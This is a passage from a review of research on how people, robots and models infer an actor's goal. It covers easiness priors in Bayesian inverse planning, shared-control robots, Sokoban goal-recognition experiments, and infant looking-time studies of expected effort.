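One scenario that Ying and colleagues used to test NIPE shows what the observer loses. The gold trophy is two steps east of a player called Alice, the silver is three steps south, and the bronze is five steps south. Alice walks four steps south, past the silver trophy, and is now one step from both the silver and the bronze.

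The table gives the probabilities of gold, silver and bronze, in that order, as rounded percentages. They come from the whole-path formula, with β set to 1 and the shortest path used as the cost to go.

| Prior | Before Alice moves | After three steps south | After four steps south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33, 33, 33 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 12, 88 |
| Reciprocal, 1/C | 48, 32, 19 | 0, 62, 37 | 0, 18, 82 |
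| Exponential, β = 1 | 71, 26, 4 | 1, 88, 12 | 0, 50, 50 |

For the first three steps, Alice's path fits silver and bronze equally well, so any preference between them comes from the prior. The fourth step is a detour for someone who wants silver, and it multiplies the odds in favour of bronze by 7.4. That outweighs the reciprocal prior, which favoured silver by only 5 to 3. The exponential prior favoured silver by 7.4 to 1, so under that prior the two goals are now equally likely.

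The same tie would appear if Alice had started two steps south of the bronze trophy and walked three steps north, passing it. With a uniform prior, the probability of bronze would then be only 6%. A steeper prior causes a larger error than the tie. If β is 2 in the exponential prior and still 1 in the likelihood, silver remains 7.4 times as probable as bronze after Alice has walked past the silver trophy.

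These figures hold only if she could have stepped over the silver trophy without picking it up. In a model where the episode ends as soon as she reaches her goal, walking past the silver trophy shows that it wasn't her goal, under any prior.

Human participants strongly favoured bronze in this scenario, and so did NIPE, which uses the reciprocal prior. The March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated silver most likely. Ying and colleagues suggest this may be because silver was closer to Alice.

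The scenario was one of 18. In some, the trophies were behind locked doors, and the rules about which key opened which door varied. Others had no doors, and the text gave distances and directions. Ying and colleagues recruited 46 people, each of whom read seven scenarios and rated whether each trophy was the player's goal, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Between 14 and 16 people rated each scenario. NIPE's probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.927, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 and 0.100 for GPT-3.5.

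The researchers excluded six people who disagreed with the majority about the most likely trophy in at least five of their seven scenarios. That is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it would also remove anyone who consistently used a different prior from everyone else.

The high correlation is evidence for inverse planning as a whole, but only weak evidence for the prior, because an untested version of NIPE with a uniform prior would often give similar results. In another scenario, the gold trophy is five steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south of her, and the bronze is five steps west of the silver. Alice takes one step south. With β at 1, NIPE's softmax and a uniform prior give silver 57%, bronze 35% and gold 8%. The reciprocal prior changes these to 76%, 18% and 6%. The order is the same, so a model with either prior could correlate well with people's ratings.

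In one scenario with locked doors, gold is behind two doors, silver is behind one and bronze is in the open, and Alice picks up one key. The key suggests that she wants silver or gold, and an easiness prior favours silver because it is behind fewer doors. But a reader might also choose silver because the text mentions only one key, or choose gold because it is usually the top prize. To isolate the effect of ease, an experiment would need to swap the trophies while keeping the distances and wording the same.

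### Predicting the nearest goal

Some robots use the nearest-goal rule deliberately. Dragan and Srinivasa call it amnesic prediction because it uses the operator's current position and ignores the route taken to reach it. They contrast it with memory-based prediction, which uses the detour formula. The nearest-goal rule is simple to compute, but the cancellation shows that it implicitly assumes an exponential easiness prior. It picks the same goal as a route-based predictor with that prior, provided that both measure distance in the same way.

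Dragan and Srinivasa compared the memory-based predictor with the nearest-goal rule on recordings of eight people controlling a robot arm with body movements, which a camera tracked. The researchers always asked them to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. They ran both predictors at every point along each recorded movement, and the memory-based predictor was right much more of the time. In one recording, the nearest-goal rule switched to the correct object only at the very end, when the hand was closer to it.

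The test put the nearest-goal rule at a disadvantage by leaving out trials in which the person wanted the closer object, which the rule would usually have predicted correctly from start to finish. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that including those trials would have raised the rule's average success rate by almost 50 percentage points. The memory-based predictor still did better after that adjustment. Its advantage did not come from a detailed model of how people move, since it scored movements with a rough measure based on the speed of the hand.

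While participants controlled the arm, the robot used the nearest-goal rule in half of the tasks, so it began by predicting the wrong object. In the other half, the researchers told it the right one. Tasks with the wrong prediction took about 30 seconds longer, and the average task took 28 seconds. The delay depended heavily on how readily the robot took over. In the aggressive mode it took full control once its confidence passed a threshold, and in the timid mode it only added some help. The researchers calculated that the aggressive mode would save time overall if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. A robot that always expects the nearer object would meet that condition only if people wanted the farther one less than about one time in six.

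The robot's measure of confidence also rose as the predicted object got closer, so such a robot relies on nearness both to choose the goal and to decide how sure it is. People could correct it by pulling against its movement, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, an expanded account of the research, that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

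An easiness prior can correct a weakness in the memory-based predictor. When one goal lies directly behind another, a straight path fits both, and the formula gives them equal probabilities. If the hand then drifts slightly to one side, the formula gives the farther goal a higher probability, because the drift is a bigger detour on the way to the nearer one. Suppose the goals are 5 and 15 steps straight ahead, and the hand has moved three steps forward and one to the side. With path length as the cost and β at 1, a uniform prior gives the farther goal 55%, while the reciprocal prior gives the nearer goal 71%.

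Dragan and Srinivasa suggest a prior that prefers closer goals for cases like this, where the goals lie along the same line. They point out that people make similar mistakes. When someone crosses a crowded room to talk to a friend at the back, others along the way may stop them, thinking they are the ones being approached.

Later shared-control systems have kept much of this approach. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) estimates the operator's goal from how efficiently their inputs would reach each candidate. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as a widely used framework for estimating intent. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) instead trains goal inference and assistance together, so that each can adapt to the other. In such a system, a preference for near goals could come from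 the training tasks as well as from a hand-written prior.

### Ease hidden in the likelihood

A model can also favour near goals when its prior is uniform. In the examples so far, each step carries a fixed penalty, so the difference between a good step and a bad one is the same at any distance. Many models from reinforcement learning use a discount factor instead. Moving carries no penalty, but a reward loses value with every step the actor has to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it is one step away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away.

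This means that distant goals only weakly influence which action an actor takes. The table shows an actor who can step towards a goal or away from it. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, and β is 10.

| Steps to the goal | Value of a step towards it | Value of a step away | Probability of stepping towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
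| 30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.52 |

When the goal is 30 steps away, the actor moves almost at random because both directions have almost no value. An observer using this model expects people with distant goals to wander, and so infers that someone walking purposefully is near their goal.

The effect of discounting builds up as the actor moves, while the influence of a prior doesn't. Suppose two goals lie in the same direction, 10 and 20 steps away, with equal priors, and the actor walks nine steps towards both. The odds stay even with a fixed cost per step, but with discounting each step is slightly more probable under the nearer goal, and after nine steps that goal's probability reaches 89%. With a fixed cost per step and a prior inversely proportional to distance, it would have started at 67% and stayed there.

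The effect can also favour the more distant goal. A step away from both goals has a probability of 0.15 if the actor's goal is 2 steps away and 0.32 if it is 10 steps away, so it is stronger evidence against the near goal. Discounting therefore makes distant goals hard to confirm and hard to rule out, while an easiness prior makes them less likely from the start.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found this effect in their Boltzmann-rational comparison model, which had a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9. In the maze where the actor later turned back for a second key, the model gave the red gem the highest probability during the first eight steps. The researchers traced this to discounting, which made a move to the right more probable if the goal was the red gem than if it was either of the two gems farther away. In another maze, the probability of the red gem rose, then fell slightly when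 the actor strayed from the best route to it. The red gem remained the most likely goal even after the actor had used the only key on a door leading to the blue gem.

The method based on the detour formula also had a uniform prior, but it did not favour the red gem in this way. It had other problems, such as being slow to recognise the blue gem as the goal when the actor turned back. In the first maze, ratings from the eight people in the pilot study had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the limited planner, which began by treating all three gems as possible goals. This weakly suggests that people do not favour near goals as strongly as the discounted model does.

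A researcher testing an easiness prior needs to rule out this effect first. If a discounted model with a uniform prior matches people's guesses, the participants may still be favouring near goals. If adding an easiness prior to such a model worsens the fit, this may be because the model now counts ease twice.

Distance can also enter the likelihood through the timing of the observation. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models how people guess an actor's goal from a single picture. The model assumes that the picture was equally likely to capture any point on her path, so the chance of catching her at a particular point is 1 divided by the path's length. If a 5-step path and a 15-step path both pass through the square where she stands, the picture is three times as likely if she is on the shorter one. With a uniform prior, this likelihood gives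 the same 3-to-1 odds as the reciprocal prior.

The model's guesses correlated strongly with people's in three settings, each with 200 participants. When an actor stood near a blue gem, people inferred that she wanted it, although they didn't know where she had come from. The nearest-goal rule makes more sense here, since the observer hasn't seen a route that the rule would ignore. But when the actor stood beside a green key, people inferred that she wanted a blue gem behind a locked door, so they were not just choosing the nearest gem. Chandra and colleagues' algorithm and the slower one they compared it with both divide by path length, so the results do not show whether people make that adjustment.

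Whether models should assume that people pursue easy goals depends on how the observer came to see the actor. Suppose equal numbers of people set out on 5-step and 15-step walks, and someone photographs the corridor at a random moment. The photograph will catch three times as many people on the long walk, because they spend three times as long walking. But each of them is only a third as likely to be at a particular spot, so a person seen at that spot is equally likely to be on either walk. The 3-to-1 preference for the short walk appears only if the two goals are equally common among the people photographed, rather than among the people who set out.

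## The Sokoban experiment on goal difficulty

To test directly whether people start with an easiness prior, Zhang and colleagues asked them what an actor in the puzzle game Sokoban was aiming for before the actor had moved. This is the study that produced the formula with 5 added to every path length. *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines*, a doctoral thesis (Zhang, 2024), describes the same experiment more fully.

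The player moves a worker one square at a time, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. To push a box left, the worker has to stand on its right, and getting there may require a long walk or first pushing the box the wrong way. Two neighbouring target squares can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. For instance, once a box is against a long wall, the worker can push it along the wall but can't get behind it to push it away, so it may be easy to get the box to a target beside the wall but impossible to get it to one a square further out.

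### The design

Zhang and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded five who took an abnormal amount of time or number of steps on more than three puzzles. The participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles themselves, including nine that had no solution.

They saw the same maps again with two possible targets, marked A and B, and judged which one an actor was trying to reach. They chose among six answers, from "very confident A" to "very confident B", with no neutral answer. The researchers converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so "slightly confident" in a goal counts as 0.6 and "very confident" as 1.

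Each participant made 69 judgements in random order. In 20, they saw the map without any actions. In another 40, they saw the actor's first three moves. The walls forced the first two moves, so the actor's first real choice was the third, which the researchers call the key step. In the remaining nine, the actor pressed a button to declare the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers included these fillers to remind participants that an actor's goal might be impossible, and did not analyse the answers.

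The maps came in three types. On action maps, the two goals call for different moves at the key step. On easy-goal maps, one goal is easy and the other is hard or impossible, and the same key step suits both. On competing-path maps, one goal has a single good route and the other has two, so an actor choosing between the two routes might be expected to hesitate. On the easy-goal and competing-path maps, the researchers varied how long the actor paused before making the key move.

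The researchers made a goal unsolvable by moving it to an adjacent square that the box could not reach, or to an unreachable square with similar properties, such as the same distance from the start. How close the targets look on the map therefore probably does not fully explain the preference for solvable goals.

### Judgements before any action

When only one of the two goals was solvable and no action was visible, 61% of answers favoured the solvable goal, and the average confidence in it was 0.59. The preference was clear but weak. On action maps the average was 0.56, and most participants were only slightly confident. The average would also be 0.56 if 80% of participants answered "slightly confident" in the solvable goal and 20% answered "slightly confident" in the other.

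The paper converts the answers to the probability of goal A, while the thesis converts them to the probability of goal B. This makes the signs in the regression results hard to interpret, but the sizes are clear enough. Changing one goal from unsolvable to solvable moved the average answer by between 0.04 and 0.10.

The preference was stronger on easy-goal maps, where average confidence in the easier goal was 0.69 and many participants were very confident. Zhang and colleagues then compared the maps where the harder goal was impossible with similar maps where it was only hard. Participants favoured the easier goal in both cases, with no significant difference between them.

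That result led the researchers to the easiness formula, which can produce both the weak preference and the stronger one. If the easier goal is 5 steps away and the harder one 17, the formula gives the easier goal 69%. If the only solvable goal is 19 steps away and the other is impossible, the formula gives the solvable goal just 56%, because it treats the impossible goal as only slightly harder.

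Across the 20 maps, the formula's predictions correlated closely with participants' average answers (r = 0.91), but with so few maps the 95% confidence interval is fairly wide, roughly 0.78 to 0.96. The maps are also not fully independent, because the researchers made several versions of each one by moving a goal. Part of the correlation may come from the difference between map types. Answers averaged near 0.7 on the easy-goal maps and nearer 0.5 on the others, so a formula that only separated these two groups would also correlate well with the answers.

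A high correlation also does not show that the formula's constants are right. Replacing 5 with 20 would bring every prediction closer to 50% but leave the maps in much the same order, so the correlation might hardly change. The result supports the general pattern that a bigger difference in path length goes with a stronger preference.

The researchers also added the formula later. In the document they registered before collecting data, which Zhang reproduces in the thesis, they predicted a preference for solvable goals and planned to compare a uniform prior with one weighted by solvability, but did not mention an easiness prior. Devising a formula after seeing an unexpected pattern is legitimate, but they tested this one on the same 20 averages that suggested it.

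### Judgements after the actor moved

The table shows how average confidence changed once participants had seen the three moves.

| Maps | Confidence in | No actions | Evidence for that goal | Evidence for the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | the solvable goal | 0.56 | 0.81 (move towards it) | 0.24 (move towards the unsolvable goal) |
| Easy-goal | the easier goal | 0.69 | 0.86 (short pause) | 0.75 (long pause) |
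| Competing-path | the goal with one good route | 0.50 | 0.58 (short pause) | 0.56 (long pause) |

On action maps, a single informative move affected participants' judgments far more than solvability did. Participants readily concluded that the actor was heading for an impossible goal if the move pointed toward it.

They could have been even more confident. When participants had solved these puzzles themselves, 88% had made the move that the researchers associated with their goal. If the other 12% made the opposite move and the solvable goal starts with a probability of 56%, Bayes' rule raises that to 90% after a move towards that goal and lowers it to 15% after a move towards the other one. Participants' averages were 81% and 24%. The starting probability matters little after an informative move, since starting from 50% would have given 88% and 12%.

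The easy-goal results are less intuitive. The researchers expected a long pause to make the easy goal less likely, yet confidence in it rose from 0.69 to 0.75, probably because the key step itself favoured the easy goal. The step lies on a good route to either target, but someone working on the harder puzzle might well have tried something else. This extra evidence was present whether the pause was short or long, and the long pause partly offset it. The odds of the easy goal were about twice as high after a short pause as after a long one.

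On competing-path maps, the length of the pause hardly mattered, perhaps because it is a poor clue there. Participants solving the puzzles paused for an average of 6.8 seconds when their goal had two good routes and 5.9 seconds when it had one. Whether the goal with two routes was solvable still shifted the average answer by about 0.08 to 0.14, even after participants had seen the actor move. The paper's general conclusion that solvability has little influence once actions are visible is therefore too broad. It holds where the actions clearly distinguish between the goals.

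### What a pause can reveal

The idea of using pauses came from an earlier experiment in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023), in which 50 people watched 13 pairs of Sokoban clips. The two clips in a pair had the same map, the same two goals and the same three moves, but the actor paused before the third move for half a second in one and three seconds in the other. Participants chose the harder goal more often after the long pause.

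Even then, participants chose the easier goal more often than not. The researchers' algorithm, which combined actions and pauses with a uniform prior, favoured the harder goal after a long pause. The researchers suggested that the algorithm treated a three-second pause on an easy puzzle as much less likely than people did. An easiness prior could also explain the difference, because an observer who expects easy goals needs a longer pause to change their mind. The experiment could not separate the two explanations because, unlike the later 2024 study, it collected no judgements before the actor moved.

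Pauses do carry information about goals. In another part of the 2023 study, the same 50 people solved 24 puzzles with a single box, and the algorithm was used to infer which of four targets each player had been given. The first move was always forced, so only the time before it could help identify the target. The algorithm gave the true target an average rank of 1.75, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

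But a pause can have many causes. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues studied how observers interpret a pause when they already know the goal. Participants watched a Rush Hour puzzle sit untouched for a while before a character called Alex solved it. In one experiment, 120 people judged how much of the pause Alex had spent daydreaming, and in another, 120 judged how much of the solution Alex had remembered from a previous attempt. A model that estimated how much thinking each puzzle required had a correlation of 0.92 with the daydreaming judgements and 0.90 with the memory judgements. A simpler model, based only on the number of moves in the solution, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.23.

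These results help explain why a long pause reduced confidence in the easy goal so little. An actor who takes several seconds over a simple push may be distracted. The results also show that observers can judge how much thought a puzzle requires and do not rely on the length of its solution. The easiness formula uses only that length, so a formula based on thinking time might fit participants' answers at least as well.

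An actor may also pause because she hasn't decided what she wants. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) found in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* that when people watch someone choose between two items, they take a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. By the same reasoning, a long pause where the routes to two targets divide suggests that the actor likes both about equally. The Sokoban models leave out this possibility because the actor in each model has a fixed goal from the start.

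### The adaptive lookahead planner

To predict pauses as well as moves, an observer needs a model of how long people think. Most goal recognition programs use offline planners, which find a complete plan before the first move. Zhang and colleagues instead wrote an online planner, which, like Zhi-Xuan's limited planner, alternates between searching and moving. They call it the adaptive lookahead planner because the amount of searching varies from move to move.

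At each position, the planner builds a tree of possible moves and their consequences. It explores one branch at a time, dividing its effort between branches that look promising and branches it has barely examined. It estimates how far each new position is from the goal and uses these estimates to update the expected cost of the moves available now. After every round it may stop and act. The probability of stopping depends on how close the two best moves are. With the constants from the 2023 paper, the calculation is

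I = v₁ / (1.2 v₂ − v₁)

P(stop) = n / (n + 10,000 × I × exp(−n / I))

where v₁ is the estimated cost of the best move, v₂ is that of the second-best, and n is the number of rounds so far. When the two moves have equal costs, I is 5, and after 20 rounds the planner has only a 2% chance of stopping at that point. If the best move has a cost of 10 and the next best 12, I falls to 2.3, and the chance of stopping after 20 rounds is 85%. The planner therefore thinks longest when it has two moves that look equally good. This reflects a common theory in psychology, that people gather evidence until one option is clearly ahead.

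For the 2024 study, the researchers also let the planner give up. It records every position it considers and marks the goal as unsolvable if it goes long enough without finding a new one.

The planner matched participants' puzzle-solving in several respects. On action maps, it made the expected move 82% of the time, compared with 88% for people. After the researchers scaled its planning time to match people's overall, it spent an average of 1.4 seconds on the key step for easy goals and 8.2 seconds for hard ones, while people averaged 2.8 and 7.8. But it took about 36 steps to recognise an impossible puzzle, compared with 15 for people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people doing online experiments may be impatient. Impatient participants may give up before working out that the goal is impossible, so the 15 steps may overstate how quickly people recognise it.

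### Fifteen models of the observer

Zhang and colleagues then tested which combination of prior and likelihood best predicted participants' judgements. The three priors were a uniform prior, one from the easiness formula, and an "empirical" prior that they describe as based on the puzzle-solving data. The experimenters had set all the goals in that phase, so the data could show how hard each goal was but not how often people would choose it.

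They paired each prior with five likelihoods. The first was the offline method of Ramírez and Geffner. For the second and third, they ran the lookahead planner 100 times for each goal and counted how often it made the observed key step. One of these two also included a term for the pause. The last two used the same calculations with participants' own moves and pauses instead of the simulations.

The table, from the thesis, gives the log-likelihood of the human judgements under each model, relative to the worst model. Higher scores are better.

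| Likelihood | Uniform prior | Easiness prior | Empirical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline planner | 0 | 52 | 54 |
| Lookahead planner, moves and pauses | 1,443 | 1,556 | 1,551 |
| Lookahead planner, moves only | 1,479 | 1,586 | 1,582 |
| Participants' behaviour, moves and pauses | 1,516 | 1,501 | 1,504 |
| Participants' behaviour, moves only | 1,407 | 1,514 | 1,505 |

The best model combines the easiness prior with the lookahead planner's moves. Replacing the easiness prior with a uniform one lowers the model's score by 107, while replacing the lookahead planner with the offline one lowers it by more than 1,500. The researchers call the prior's contribution "important but small". If the score covers the roughly 3,800 answers that 95 people gave to the 40 maps with actions, the easiness prior makes each answer about 3% more probable under the model, on average.

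The offline planner scored low partly because of how the researchers chose the maps. It ranks any solvable goal above any unsolvable one, while participants followed the actor's move towards the unsolvable goal. It also gives both goals the same probability on the easy-goal and competing-path maps, where the key step fits an optimal plan for either. There is some evidence of the same weakness elsewhere. In *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, Treger (2022) found that no existing algorithm based on rational planning could account for people's decisions in a simple task of recognising a movement's goal.

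The easiness prior raised the score for four of the five likelihoods. For the fifth, based on participants' own moves and pauses, the uniform prior scored 15 points higher. Starting from moves alone with a uniform prior, adding pauses raised the score by 109 points, almost exactly as much as switching to the easiness prior did. Doing both gave no further improvement. The pauses and the prior may reflect the same preference for easy goals. People's thinking times probably vary more on hard puzzles than on easy ones, and a likelihood that spreads its probability over a wide range of times gives most of those times less probability. The model can therefore give more probability to the easy goal even with a uniform prior, much as the discounted models did for near goals.

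The table also shows that timing did not reliably improve the predictions. For the lookahead planner, including pauses improved predictions on easy-goal maps but worsened them on the other two types, for a net loss of about 30 points. The easiness and empirical priors differ by only a few points, which is too little to favour either one.

In the thesis, Zhang concludes from these scores that a uniform prior "may remain a viable and pragmatic choice" for modelling how people judge each other's goals, although a personal assistant with a uniform prior would be of little use.

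### A belief about actors, or a way to choose between two squares

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people have a prior that takes solvability and difficulty into account. When participants were asked to pick a goal without seeing any actions, they preferred the easier one. It is harder to establish whether they believe that actors tend to pursue easy goals.

The answer scale had no middle option, so even a participant with no idea had to lean one way. Difficulty was the most obvious difference between the two targets, especially for someone who had just struggled with one of them. Using difficulty to break the tie could easily account for the weak preferences on action maps. It explains the answers on easy-goal maps less well, because someone who was only breaking a tie should have answered "slightly confident", and many participants were very confident. Some of them may have been confident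 that one goal was easier, rather than that it was the one being pursued.

The random order creates another difficulty. Each map without actions also appeared in two clips of an actor moving on it, with the same goals. In about two-thirds of cases, a participant had already seen at least one of these clips before making the judgement that was supposed to come before any evidence. On action maps, the two clips shifted judgements in opposite directions, so their effects would tend to cancel out. On easy-goal maps, both clips increased confidence in the easy goal, so they may account for part of the 0.69. Analysing only the maps that each participant first saw without actions would show how large this effect is.

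Attempting the puzzles first also taught participants how often goals in this game were solvable. Of the 23 puzzles they attempted, 14 (61%) were solvable. When they judged goals without seeing any actions, 61% of their answers favoured the solvable goal. The match may be a coincidence, but a participant who pictured the actor as someone taking the same test would have had good reason to expect about 61% of the actor's goals to be solvable. The preference might be much stronger outside the laboratory, where fewer of the goals people pursue are impossible. Experience of the test less easily explains why participants preferred the easier of two solvable goals.

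Zhang addresses a related objection in the thesis. Some psychologists use "prior" for a belief held before any reasoning, but participants in this experiment had to study a map and work out how hard each goal was. Zhang uses the word for any judgement made without seeing the actor's behaviour. This definition is reasonable for a Bayesian model, but it includes hasty guesses as well as settled expectations about people.

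We can tell these apart by adding evidence, because a prior should continue to influence the answer, while a tie-breaker should have no effect once there is no tie. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the tie-breaker account, suggesting that people look at actions first and turn to other clues only if the actions are uninformative. On action maps, adding solvability to the regression did not improve it enough to justify the extra terms.

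The averages are less clear-cut. Suppose the key step multiplies the odds by 3.7, which is about how far participants' answers moved. If the prior favours the solvable goal at 56%, Bayes' rule gives that goal 82% when the actor moves towards it, and gives the unsolvable goal 74% when the actor moves the other way. With a uniform prior, the two figures would be equal. Participants' averages were 81% and 76%. This five-point gap falls between the eight points that a constant prior predicts and the zero that a pure tie-breaker predicts. An effect of this size could easily be too small to justify including in the regression.

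Studies of other social judgements suggest that people bring assumptions about actors to a task like this. In an experiment on how people divide money, observers learned to predict someone's choices from how long each decision took, although they did best when they could also see the decisions, according to Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others*. Observers who saw neither the decisions nor the times still did slightly better than chance, as PsyPost's *decision speed a new window into hidden social preferences* reports. They must have had expectations about people in general that were partly right. The Sokoban judgements made without seeing any actions can't be checked for accuracy in this way, because no actor had chosen between the two targets and neither answer could be correct.

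Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of those judgements. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) describes a similar task in which people watched part of a Sokoban game and rated each possible goal from 1 to 5. In some games, the player got stuck. But participants always saw some of the actions before rating, so their ratings do not measure their prior beliefs about the goal. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, have since extended the research to observers that can seek information about an actor's goal.

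A variation could test whether the preference reflects a belief about what actors choose. The experimenter would tell half of the participants that the actor had picked one of the two targets, and the other half that a coin toss had determined the target. If participants expect actors to choose easy goals, only the first group should favour the easier target. If both groups favoured it equally, the preference would have little to do with actors' choices.

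Another variation would attach a prize to each target. The two target squares in the experiment had no stated value, so the challenge was an actor's only reason to choose the harder one. Zhang and colleagues began their 2023 paper with a more typical case, in which a friend playing a board game may be pursuing an easy goal with a low reward or a difficult one with a high reward. An observer who favours the easier target when the prizes are equal might well favour the harder one when it is worth more.

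## Whether infants and adults expect others to choose the cheaper goal

The Sokoban participants, who leaned towards the easier of two targets, were adults who had just attempted the puzzles themselves. Developmental psychologists have looked for a similar tendency in infants, who have had much less time to learn what people usually do. The infant results are easy to misread because two different expectations can look like a belief that people avoid effort.

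An onlooker who knows that the woman in the lobby is going to the library will probably expect her to walk straight there. This expectation of path efficiency belongs to the likelihood, so a model with a uniform prior includes it too. If he doesn't know where she is going, he may also expect her to pick whichever room is closer. Only this second expectation, which is about goal choice, supports an easiness prior, and an onlooker could easily have the first without it.

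### Path efficiency at six months

Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers show them two versions of an event and time how long they watch each. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reports three experiments that used this method with 60 infants. In the first, a ball with a face jumped over tall barriers to reach a cone, going no higher than it needed to. The ball then faced a much lower barrier. Infants watched for an average of 16.2 seconds when it still jumped high and 11.4 seconds when it jumped low.

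In the second experiment, the barriers stood beyond the cone, so all the jumps were unnecessary. Infants showed no significant preference between high and low jumps, so they do not simply like watching high ones. A third group saw the same unnecessary jumps and then, for the first time, a low barrier in the ball's way. These infants again looked longer at the high jump, although the ball had never behaved efficiently before.

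Six-month-olds therefore seem to expect an actor to take a low-effort path. But each scene had only one cone, so the experiments could not test which of two goals the infants would expect the ball to choose.

### Choosing between two identical objects

Scott and Baillargeon (2013), in *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?*, showed 16-month-olds a woman sitting behind two identical toy pigs. She took each pig twice, with equal effort, which suggested that she wanted a pig and did not mind which. An experimenter then put one pig under a transparent cover and the other in an open container. To get either pig, the woman would have to pull its support towards her and grasp the pig, but she would have to lift the cover before she could grasp the covered one. Infants looked about six seconds longer when she reached for the covered pig.

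In another version, the woman had always chosen a toy apple over a pig, and the apple was now under the cover. Infants looked longer when she went for the pig, even though it was easier to get, so they were not just interested in the cover. They also expected her to choose the pig that was easier for her to reach, rather than the one that was easier for them. When the researchers turned the openings so that one pig was easier for the woman but not for the infant, infants still looked longer if she chose the pig that was harder for her.

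A second experiment tested mental effort. One pig was under a transparent cover and the other under an opaque one, so both took similar movements to reach, but the woman could see only one. Infants looked longer when she reached for the hidden pig. Scott and Baillargeon's explanation is that a visible object is easier to keep in mind. Alternatively, the infants may simply have expected people to reach for what they can see.

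Younger infants have given less consistent results. In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (2020), Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues showed 10-month-olds an animated character with two identical bananas, one behind a low wall and one behind a high wall. In Experiment 2a, 14 of the 24 infants looked longer when the character jumped the high wall. The Bayes factor was 5.38, meaning the data were about five times as probable if the choice affected looking time as if it did not. But the effect was not significant in a conventional test (p = 0.22).

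The researchers suspected that sound effects had kept drawing the infants' attention back to the screen, so they removed the sounds and repeated the experiment with 24 new infants. In this version, Experiment 2b, the average difference was in the opposite direction but again not significant. When they analysed the two experiments together, they found no effect of the character's choice (p = 0.92).

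Danger can make a goal less attractive even when reaching it takes no extra effort. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed infants a character choosing between two identical targets, one across a shallow trench and one across a deep one. The jumps were the same, but a fall into the deep trench would be worse. Infants of about 13 months looked longer when the character jumped the deep trench, and the researchers replicated the result online with infants aged 12 to 15 months.

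| Study | Age in months | Infants | Costlier option | Seconds looking at costlier choice | Seconds looking at cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and Baillargeon, Experiment 1 | 16 | 16 | One more step | 19.7 | 13.7 |
| Scott and Baillargeon, Experiment 2 | 16 | 16 | Pig out of sight | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues, Experiment 2a | 10 | 24 | Higher wall | 29.9 | 27.1 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues, Experiment 2b | 10 | 24 | Higher wall | 21.0 | 25.5 |
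| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 13 | 30 | Deeper trench | 26.5 | 21.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 12–15 | 42 | Deeper trench | 22.4 | 17.6 |

In Scott and Baillargeon's experiments, each infant saw only one of the two choices, so each average comes from just eight infants. In the other experiments, every infant saw both.

### Why the younger infants may have failed

Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that the infants may not have considered the bananas equally valuable. If the character jumps a high wall when a low one is available, an infant could suppose that the banana behind the high wall is better, so neither choice would be surprising. Infants of this age do seem able to reason this way. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) found that infants expected an actor to prefer the goal it had worked harder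 to reach.

The introductory clips may have encouraged this inference. The high wall was always on the same side, so before the test, infants had repeatedly seen the character make a high jump for the banana on that side and a low jump for the other banana. In Scott and Baillargeon's experiments, by contrast, the woman had spent equal effort on both pigs, and in the trench experiments, the character had crossed trenches of medium depth on both sides.

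This cannot be the whole explanation, because 10-month-olds also gave inconsistent results in the trench experiments. Perhaps they do not yet compare the option a character chose with the one it passed over. They may see the character approach a banana, take that banana as the goal, and judge only whether the jump was an efficient way to reach it. They would then expect the character to take an efficient path to its goal, but have no expectation about which goal it would choose.

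### Where infants look before the actor chooses

Seeing an actor choose can change what an infant thinks the objects are worth. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, avoided this problem by measuring where 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months looked before the actor had chosen. The infants watched a video of a small blue character in front of a wall with two doors, one nearer than the other, and an identical red ball behind each. Both doors opened, the character began to move, and the video froze before its destination was clear. An eye tracker recorded the infants' gaze for the next ten seconds.

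Infants looked at the nearer ball for 60.6% of the time they spent looking at either ball. The Bayes factor was 73.6 in favour of a real preference over an even split. This looks like good evidence that they expected the character to go to the nearer ball.

But infants might look at whatever is closest to the character, whether or not it is a goal. To check, the researchers also showed each infant the same scene without the balls. The infants spent 53.5% of their looking time on the nearer door, and the Bayes factor against an even split was 0.4, which is weak evidence that they had no preference. When the researchers compared the two scenes, the Bayes factor was 0.8, so the data were about equally probable whether or not the balls made a difference.

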